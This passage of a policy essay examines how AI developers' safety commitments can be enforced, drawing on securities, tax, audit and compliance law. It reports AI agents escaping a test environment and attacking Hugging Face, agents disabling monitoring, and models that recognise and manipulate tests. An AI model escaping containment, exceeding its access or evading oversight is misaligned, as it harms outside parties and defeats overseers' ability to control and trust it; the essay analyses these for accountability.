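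No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. SolarWinds said it would disprove the remaining claim. In November 2025, after its leadership changed, the SEC dropped the case permanently, and SolarWinds paid nothing. The SEC said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The 2024 ruling therefore shows which kinds of statement can support a claim, but not how much evidence is needed to prove one.

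Like the Security Statement, a safety framework is a detailed account of a company's controls, published on its website for readers who are mostly not investors. But the Security Statement described what SolarWinds already did, while much of a framework describes what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous. A broken promise is not automatically a false statement, because the company may have meant it at the time and changed its mind later. A judge could treat xAI's limit on lying as a false statement if xAI never intended to apply it, but would need internal records to establish that. xAI's publication of the scores would also count in its favour.

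For this reason, a system card is often a better basis for a misstatement claim than a framework. In a system card, the developer reports who tested the model, which tests they ran and what they found, all of which happened before publication. Google's claim that it had run "additional safety evaluations" on its Deep Think update is equally suitable, because it would be false if Google had run none.

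### False claims about AI

American agencies have brought many cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI or what their AI could do. The companies in this table settled, generally without admitting wrongdoing.

| Company | Agency and year | What the company claimed | The agency's account | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 |
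| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with most orders | None |
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2025 | It offered a "robot lawyer" | It had never tested the product against a human lawyer's work | $193,000 |
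| accessiBe | FTC, 2025 | Its AI could make any website meet accessibility guidelines | It could not | $1 million |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | It was 53% accurate on general text | None |

The most serious case concerns Nate, a private start-up with a shopping app. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC accused its founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the charges, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand, and the automation rate was effectively zero. Securities-fraud law therefore already applies to what a private AI company tells its investors. Since its public offering, Anthropic also has public shareholders who can sue if it misleads them about its safety work.

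These cases continued after the administration changed in 2025. That February, the SEC set up a unit whose work includes fraud involving AI, and the FTC finalised several of the settlements in the table. But in December 2025 the FTC set aside an order from its 2024 case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed fake reviews. The agency said the order placed an unjustified burden on innovation. The complaint had depended on what customers could do with the tool, not on a false statement by the company about its AI.

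This difference may explain why misstatement cases have lasted. Officials who disagree about how much to regulate AI can still agree that a company should not advertise 98% accuracy when the figure is 53%. But most of these companies were small, and the agencies mainly had to show whether a product worked as advertised. To judge a frontier developer's claims about its internal testing, an agency needs records that only the developer has.

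### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case concerns claims of that harder kind. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, Xinhua reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other customer-facing models, data or applications.

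On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. The state's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in test environments secure enough to contain the models.

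The state contrasts these assurances with what it says OpenAI did:

- OpenAI deliberately left out or removed the safeguards of its public products when it trained and tested experimental models.
- In the weeks before the attack, it missed or ignored signs that agents had left the test environment.
- It learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.
- It broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its defences could not contain the models.

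One of those policies was the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. It reports that the state alleges OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring the framework called for.

If that is right, the case avoids much of the difficulty in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on the meaning of one clause. In a deception case, the state can ask what the public would have understood from everything OpenAI published about its monitoring, then compare that with the monitoring OpenAI had in July. The state still has to identify particular statements, and some are easier to test than others. "Constant oversight" is specific enough to check, while a general assurance that safeguards were appropriate might count as opinion or praise.

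The state also alleges that OpenAI disclosed only some of its incidents. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to Xinhua's account of the complaint, it had told the public about only 27. Whether this was deceptive depends on how OpenAI described the 27. It made a false statement if it presented them as a full list, but if it called them examples or explained that its review was unfinished, readers had no reason to think the list was complete. The two totals may also cover different kinds of incident. An agent that briefly exceeds its permissions inside a test is much less serious than one that attacks another company. To judge the disclosure, a court would need to know exactly what OpenAI said and when it learned of each incident, but the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public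 material.

The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on anything OpenAI said. Under California law, a public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community or many people share. The state argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against them.

Courts disagree about how far public nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply its state's nuisance law to opioid marketing and reversed a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack harmed one company rather than the public. The state's best answer is that dozens of other incidents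 occurred, some of which reached outside systems.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks the return of money people lost, the surrender of profits from the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because a judge could require specific monitoring or isolation before a test begins.

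OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the company's statement that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, told the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. Pusateri added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

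Two sources support the argument that OpenAI is not alone. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with three other non-profits that November, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports testimony to Congress by groups such as METR that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on prompt instructions to restrain them.

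That evidence could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a court will consider whether its conduct was reasonable, but it helps much less against the deception claim. The auditors in *Simon* also showed that their profession would have written the footnote in much the same way, but the jury could still find that it misled shareholders. Even if every laboratory monitored its tests poorly, a company that told the public its own tests were under constant oversight would have misled people. OpenAI's improvements since July are relevant to what a court should order now, but not to whether its earlier assurances were accurate.

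The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", which means it believes them but has not yet proved them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of concealing the extent of its violations.

### Why the state used older laws

The first page of the complaint names two statutes, California's Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provision of its Civil Code. It does not name SB 53, the state's new law written for frontier developers.

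One explanation is that the attack was not severe enough to require a report under SB 53. State officials said it did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Access to a few datasets is much less serious than the death, injury or catastrophic harm that most reportable incidents involve. The separate provision on models that deceive their developers also requires catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047 instead. In August, OpenAI also called for rules that go beyond reporting (Fortune, 2026).

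SB 53 may still apply to other parts of OpenAI's conduct. A developer has to follow its published framework whether or not anyone is hurt, so the state could bring a separate claim if OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. But in May, two months before the attack, OpenAI designated its new Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. If the monitoring promise appears only in the older Preparedness Framework, the state would have to persuade a judge to read the two documents together. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it matters much less which document contains the promise, because the public could read both.

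The older laws have other advantages for the state. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices in general and, unlike SB 53's ban on misleading statements, has no exception for honest mistakes. It also lets a court order changes, whereas SB 53's remedy is a civil penalty. Most other states have no frontier AI law, so they have little choice but to rely on older laws. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a group of attorneys general told the company that it may have violated their states' consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

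The disadvantage of general laws is that they give developers little guidance. SB 53 at least lists the subjects a company has to address, but a developer that wants to avoid a nuisance claim has no such list and may learn how much monitoring was enough only when a court decides.

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued on June 1, five months before California, over a different set of claims. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called it the first state-led suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida also alleges deceptive practices and public nuisance, but its case concerns the finished product, and the state wants to hold Altman personally liable.

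In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office compares OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT as safe and trustworthy with evidence of errors and harm to users, including suicides and violent crimes. Some of the marketing is too vague to test. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" sounds like a boast, though a user who asked GPT-5 for medical advice might have relied on that description. Assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers are a better basis for a legal claim, because a court can examine what protections existed and whether they worked.

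Some of the evidence is also weak. Florida cites an international study in which about 45% of answers to questions about the news contained errors, but the study covered several companies' chatbots. Florida also objects that advertisements did not warn users about mistakes, although ChatGPT itself has long displayed a notice that it can make them. Boone reports that OpenAI responded to a group of state lawsuits over ChatGPT in October by saying it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it.

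Florida's subject is easier for outsiders to check than California's. Anyone can use ChatGPT and compare its behaviour with the advertisements, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked in June how closely the company was monitoring its experiments.

### Weak promises honestly described

The main limit of this approach is that a company can satisfy it by promising very little. If OpenAI had written that it sometimes tested dangerous models without live monitoring and might not notice for days if they escaped, California would have had no deception claim over the missing monitoring. The agents could still have attacked Hugging Face. The state would have had to rely on nuisance law or argue that such testing is unfair, and both require a judge to decide how much safety the public is owed.

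Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment shows the limit of misstatement law in a case without bad faith. The company publicly explained what it was dropping and why, so a reader of the new policy would not expect it to pause. Someone who thinks the old promise protected people better has a serious objection, but misstatement law does not cover it.

Companies may also respond by saying less. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers could conclude that such reports mainly help whoever sues them. The SolarWinds ruling gives companies a similar reason to say less, because the detailed statement exposed the company to trial and the vague ones did not. A lawyer concerned only with reducing that risk would replace "we review every test run within an hour" with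 "we are committed to robust oversight".

SB 53's disclosure duties limit how much a large developer can withhold, and New York's stricter duties should limit it further. Customers can also demand specifics, as many businesses do before they buy software, and a detailed answer is a statement that someone can check.

Even a weak promise is more useful when it is honest. A legislator who reads that a company "may consider" pausing can see that the law needs to require more, and a business customer can choose another supplier. If the company claims a safeguard it doesn't have, neither knows there is a problem.

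## Getting the evidence

Internal documents could settle most disputes about AI developers' commitments, but the public rarely sees them. Tax and securities authorities once depended just as heavily on what companies chose to disclose, until legislatures gave them other ways to get the facts.

### Tax shelters and client lists

A $20 million loss can look the same on a tax return whether a business failed or a promoter manufactured the loss. American taxpayers therefore have to file a separate form for any "reportable transaction". These include schemes that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has named as abusive and ones it suspects but doesn't yet understand. Other transactions are reportable because they have features that often accompany a scheme. For example, the adviser may have charged a large fee and forbidden the client to reveal the strategy, or promised to refund the fee if the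 tax benefit fails. A corporation must also report most losses of $10 million or more in a single year.

A company with a genuine loss reports it on the form and keeps the deduction, so filing does not admit wrongdoing. Disclosure can also reduce the penalty if a court later rejects the claim.

Advisers have to file too, and they must keep a list of the clients who bought each reportable scheme. If the IRS asks for the list, they have 20 business days to hand it over, so one promoter's list can lead the IRS to hundreds of returns. In 2003 clients of the accounting firm BDO Seidman tried to keep their names off such a list by claiming their dealings with the firm were confidential. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because people who join an arrangement that advisers must record can't expect to stay anonymous.

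The IRS can also demand documents with a summons, and it doesn't need evidence that anyone broke the law to do so. Under *United States v. Powell* (1964), it has to show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the material may be relevant, that it doesn't already have the material, and that it followed its own procedures.

Attorney-client privilege limits what a summons can obtain, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn* (1981). The drug company Upjohn had its lawyers send managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the IRS demanded the answers. The Court held that the privilege covered what employees told the lawyers, but not the underlying facts. An AI developer that asks its lawyers to investigate an incident may therefore be able to withhold the lawyers' interview notes, but not the logs of what the model did.

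A regulator could adapt the reportable-transaction form to AI by requiring a short filing whenever a release has a warning sign. Warning signs would include a threshold changed within three months of the release, an exception to the developer's framework, or a contract that lets the developer stop outside testers from publishing. Client lists would help less, because the IRS needs them to find a few schemes among millions of returns, while an AI regulator already knows who the frontier developers are.

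### Paying people to come forward

In 2012 the IRS paid $104 million to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had revealed how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money. He had gone to prison for his own part in the scheme. In large cases, the IRS pays whistleblowers between 15% and 30% of what it collects because of their information. The SEC pays between 10% and 30% when its penalties exceed $1 million. These awards give insiders a reason to risk their careers, though they also attract many tips that lead nowhere.

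SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to the company's directors.

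California's AI law gives whistleblower protections only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns that customers got a model before testing finished would not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the state, so "illusion" is too strong. But the general law does not help an employee outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law, and contractors who test models for a developer may have no protection under either law.

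### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Every year it inspects firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The most serious failures go in Part I.A of the inspection report. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) headed that part "Audits with Unsupported Opinions".

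The share of inspected audits with a Part I.A failure has fallen sharply. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives the results for 780 audits at 143 firms:

| Auditors | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
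| Non-US firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |

The overall rate had been 46% in 2023, according to the PCAOB. Audits of brokerage firms are still much worse. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they checked in 2025, though they count a broader range of faults in these audits.

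An unsupported opinion means that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their conclusion, not that the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own association, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates do not describe audits in general.

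It is also unclear why the rates fell. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, doubts that audits improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four's earlier progress pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, about twice the 8% that the board reported. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% in the 2023 inspections to 28% and then 5%, a drop too large to be plausibly due to chance.

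Kramer suspects that the inspections became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge a draft report privately before it is published, and the final reports on the Big Four are dated up to nine weeks apart, which might mean that some firms won changes. He admits this is speculation about a confidential process. In October the board's chairman said the board was working to identify what had produced the results.

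AI audits will have the same weakness. If an Illinois auditor finds ten failures at a developer in one year and two in the next, readers will want to know whether the developer improved or the auditor became less strict. Comparing the draft report with the final one would help, because it would show which findings the auditor removed after the developer objected. Kramer suggests that the audit committees of public companies ask their auditors for the same comparison.

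### The Justice Department's three questions

When a company's employees commit a crime, American prosecutors consider the quality of its compliance programme when deciding whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) directs them to assess whether the programme is well designed, has the resources and authority to work, and works in practice. They assess the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges.

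Prosecutors judge the design by looking at how the company identified its risks and why it built the programme as it did. A bank that checks every employee's lunch receipts but not its payments to foreign agents has put its controls in the wrong place. Prosecutors also ask whether the company changed its rules after earlier problems, and whether the people who approve transactions know when to report a concern to their superiors. They could answer these questions from risk assessments, old versions of policies and the reasons for each change.

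The other two questions are meant to detect symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts policies and creates offices that look compliant without changing its conduct. The most useful records on resources and authority are budgets, requests that managers refused, and decisions that the compliance staff stopped or changed. Prosecutors can check practice by following one case through the system. The guidance suggests that a company test its own hotline by tracking a report from start to finish, which would show whether anyone acts on reports.

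The department tells prosecutors not to treat the questions as a checklist, and says a good programme can deserve credit even if it failed to prevent an offence. An AI developer should get the same allowance, because one jailbreak does not prove that its safeguards were a sham. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* reports that, under its 2026 policy, the department still expects companies to find the root cause of misconduct and keep their business records.

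For an AI developer, the three questions lead to a fairly short list of documents. Each of them could help settle a dispute that has already arisen:

| Record to request | What to look for | Dispute it could help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Dated threshold decisions | What the company thought the threshold meant before it had the model's results | Whether OpenAI's cyber safeguards depended on autonomy |
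| Drafts and dissents | Stricter versions that staff proposed, and who rejected them | Why xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying |
| Release timelines | Whether tests of the released version finished before the public could use it | Google's Deep Think update |
| Exceptions granted | Who approved each one, why, and how often | xAI's release of models above its limit |
| Incident logs | When staff first noticed a problem and whom they told | How many losses of control OpenAI knew about |
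| Resources asked for and received | Requests that managers refused, and what got the resources instead | OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team |

A company that expects investigators to request its records will write its minutes with them in mind. Engineers' messages and automatic logs are harder to tailor, so an investigator should compare them with the minutes. If the minutes record that the safety team approved a release on Monday, but the logs show the team's tests still running on Wednesday, either the minutes are wrong or the team approved the release without the results.

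### What the public can see

Without such documents, outsiders have to rely on what companies publish. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tested how much outsiders can learn this way. Sixteen companies had signed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence of each one. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

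The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, came last with 13%.

Scores on individual commitments varied even more. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

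A company that scores zero for protecting weights may still guard them well and withhold the details because they could help an attacker. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof that they were complying. Some of the eleven companies also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect.

A high score can be just as misleading. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of these got full marks for labelling such content because they had nothing to label. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got the point for advancing safety research, although its Superalignment team was disbanded during the period assessed. The point is defensible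 because OpenAI did publish safety research, but the score does not reflect the dispute over whether the team received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

A score based on public disclosure measures only what a company has published, so it can't distinguish a company that does the work from one that only describes it well, and it gives no credit for work that a company keeps secret. It also can't show whether a commitment changed anything, since many companies would have tested their models anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and whether they would have done it without the commitment. Such a report would give outsiders more claims to check, but they would still need access to the company's records to check them.

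### What regulators can demand

SB 53 gives California some information that the public doesn't get. Besides reporting critical incidents, a large developer must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years, so that version should still exist if the Attorney General investigates.

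The state may struggle to know when to investigate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state can then issue a subpoena, but a company may reveal little in its answer, as California says OpenAI did. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside audits, according to Lawfare. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the law's definitions. In the final version, only the legislature can change them, on advice from the state's technology department, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

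Ziosi and colleagues, whose report for the Carnegie Endowment appeared in November 2026, are more favourable. They see SB 53 as a critical first step, but they also recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. In their view, the state still has to decide several basic matters, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report discloses that some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but those at Anthropic and OpenAI now work for companies that the law regulates.

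The two assessments are compatible because California has the legal power to investigate a developer but has no routine inspections like the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms.

The state has begun to fill this gap. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November a state report recommended going much further, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It calls for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a state power to order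 an emergency shutdown. Until these or similar proposals become law, SB 53 will not require any frontier developer to admit the registered auditors.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can require a provider to hand over documents and can seek a fine if an answer is false or incomplete. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through its programming interface and for the source code.

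However, such an evaluation is a fallback, not a regular inspection, and the office will find little unless its staff can test a frontier model as well as the developer can. Confidentiality rules will also prevent the office from publishing much of what it learns. The AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, so the office may struggle to examine one that only the developer's staff use.

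### Anthropic's outside reviewers

A company can also invite scrutiny that no law requires. In version 3.1 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic says it will work towards having outsiders review its Risk Reports. The reviewers would see an almost complete version of each report and publish their opinion of its reasoning, conclusions and the passages Anthropic removed. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company says it should avoid reviewers who depend entirely on AI developers for their income. The reviewers may write what they like as long as they protect confidential information.

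These are good terms, but Anthropic has to offer them only when the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition, and its executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide on the second. A report on a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not need a reviewer if the model fell short of the AI research threshold.

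The review may also come too late to affect the decision. Ordinarily, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board. The reviewers may get it up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews earlier, and calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations do this work.

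Anthropic also promises to hire an outside party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review is closer to an audit, but it does not cover whether the results were safe. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every Risk Report on time without checking whether the reports were accurate.

Employees may be a better check than either kind of reviewer. Anthropic promises to show the full Risk Reports to its regular-clearance staff, who can compare them with the public versions and with what they see at work. It also promises to protect staff who report violations, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. But employees who object in public would be criticising a company they may own shares in.

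### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods depend on test results being evidence of how a model ordinarily behaves. That assumption is becoming weaker because AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't guarantee it will always be able to rule out sabotage by its models, since the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

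Financial auditors don't have this problem, because an invoice stays the same when an auditor examines it. A closer comparison is Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

Volkswagen's engineers had written the software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and question the people responsible. But a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In that case, there is no decision to find in the records, and a developer can honestly report a good result that means less than it seems to. Internal documents can still show whether the developer looked for the problem and how it responded to any signs of it.

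A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it is capable of it, but a model that fails or declines may either lack the ability or have recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Evaluators should therefore give less weight to reassuring results than to alarming ones, and check the reassuring ones against records of the model's ordinary use. Those records have gaps too, since a rare but dangerous action may not have happened yet.

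Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. An investigator who receives an incident log from such a developer should ask which systems wrote it and which could have changed it.

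## Penalties and the enforcement record

Proving that a company broke a safety commitment will change its behaviour only if the company faces consequences for breaking it. Tax authorities have had a severe penalty for hollow compliance since 2010, but for years they hardly used it. Antitrust authorities have taken the rarer step of checking afterwards whether the conduct companies promised had the promised effect.

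### A penalty with no excuses

When Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into the tax code, it added a penalty for transactions that fail the test. The taxpayer owes the unpaid tax plus a penalty of 20% of that tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction with the return. A company that saved $10 million in tax through an undisclosed scheme would owe $14 million, plus interest.

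Taxpayers can escape many tax penalties by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Promoters used to supply a law firm's favourable opinion with a scheme so that the client could claim to have relied on it. That defence is generally unavailable for transactions that lack economic substance, as Preng, Webber and Vasquez explain in *Economic Substance Has Drawn Renewed IRS Attention* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Uninsurable Positions* (2026) adds that disclosure is the only way to get the lower penalty rate.

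Lawyers call this strict liability. The government doesn't have to prove what the taxpayer believed, but the rule is harsh on honest mistakes. The courts in *Patel* and *Liberty Global* disagreed about when the doctrine applies, so a taxpayer could take careful advice, guess wrong and still owe the penalty. The SEC's crypto cases drew a similar objection, that people were being punished under an unsettled test.

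### How the IRS left it unused

Advisers took the new penalty seriously at first and protected themselves against it, though this did not necessarily protect tax revenue. ICIJ's *Under industry pressure, IRS division blocked agents from using new law* (2024), an investigation by a consortium of journalists, describes leaked contracts in which PwC and Deloitte told clients that the firms would not be responsible for the penalty.

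In January 2011 a group of corporate tax lawyers sent the IRS a 66-page letter asking it to restrict use of the doctrine. Six months later the division that audits large businesses issued a directive containing three sentences copied from the letter. The division's head had recently worked at Skadden, a law firm that employed at least four of the letter's contributors. The IRS told ICIJ that it values outside input and must give taxpayers a chance to be heard.

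Under the directive, an agent first had to consider why the doctrine might not apply. Hani and Tebbs, writing in a tax journal, count 18 factors in that part of the review. The agent then had to justify using the doctrine, consult a manager and the agency's lawyers, and get a senior executive's approval. The taxpayer could argue against its use before the executive decided. One of the letter's authors predicted that the doctrine would be "more talked about than seen".

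The inspector general who oversees the IRS later interviewed audit teams for *The IRS Faces Challenges to Address Tax Avoidance Strategies* (TIGTA, 2024). The teams described the economic substance doctrine as almost impossible to pursue, partly because the agency's lawyers did not support them. An IRS employee had alleged in a complaint that 23 multinationals used a foreign trust structure with no purpose except to avoid American tax. Fourteen audit teams knew about the structure and eleven considered it in their examinations, but the IRS had not specifically addressed its economic substance at any of the 23 companies.

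Three IRS teams used another method, challenging the prices that the related companies charged one another. In other audits of large businesses, this approach had led to average proposed adjustments of $219 million. Managers also pointed out that taxpayers had beaten the economic substance argument in court. The inspector general did not decide whether any of the 23 companies had done anything abusive, and found no preferential treatment of large corporations.

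In April 2022 the IRS stopped requiring executive approval to assert the economic substance doctrine (Tax Controversy 360, *IRS Changes Position on Approval for Assertion of Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*, 2022). The IRS told the inspector general that it had become more experienced and comfortable with the doctrine, which is hard to reconcile with what its own audit teams said.

Practitioners disagree about what has happened since. Preng and colleagues say the IRS now raises the doctrine aggressively. In *Codified Economic Substance*, Hodes and Silva (2026) also think its use is rising, but expect staff cuts to reduce the number of audits. Gavioli, who had recently worked on these issues in the IRS's legal office, writes in *Economic Substance Doctrine, Penalty Lie In Wait For Taxpayers* (2025) that the penalty is still rare and that government lawyers conceded it in several cases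 that year.

Nobody can settle the disagreement, because the IRS publishes no separate figures on the penalty and could not tell the inspector general how many audits had considered the doctrine. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by publishing how many cases it opens, how many it drops and how often it seeks a penalty.

### Kadau and the backdated approvals

The Tax Court rejected Curtis Kadau's insurance deductions in 2025 and upheld penalties of 20%. In May 2026, after further argument, it raised the rate to 40%, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.S. Tax Court Sustains 40 Percent Accuracy-Related Penalties in Microcaptive Insurance Case* (2026).

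The arrangement failed both parts of the test. According to *Tax Court Sustains 40% Penalty in Microcaptive Case*, the money moved in a circle and never left Kadau's control, and the premiums were 2.5 to 3.5 times commercial rates. Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (2026) notes that the Kadaus conceded the doctrine's relevance to their insurance company. The court therefore did not need to decide how far the doctrine extends, so its ruling is weak evidence about less familiar schemes.

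Penalties can also come many years after the conduct. In March 2026 the Tax Court upheld a 40% penalty over a $1.1 million deduction for insurance premiums a company had paid in 2012, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Couple's Microcaptive Arrangement Penalties Backed By Tax Court* (2026). In tax cases, interest partly makes up for such a delay. A ruling on an AI safeguard fourteen years after a model's release could still punish the developer but would come too late to protect anyone from the model.

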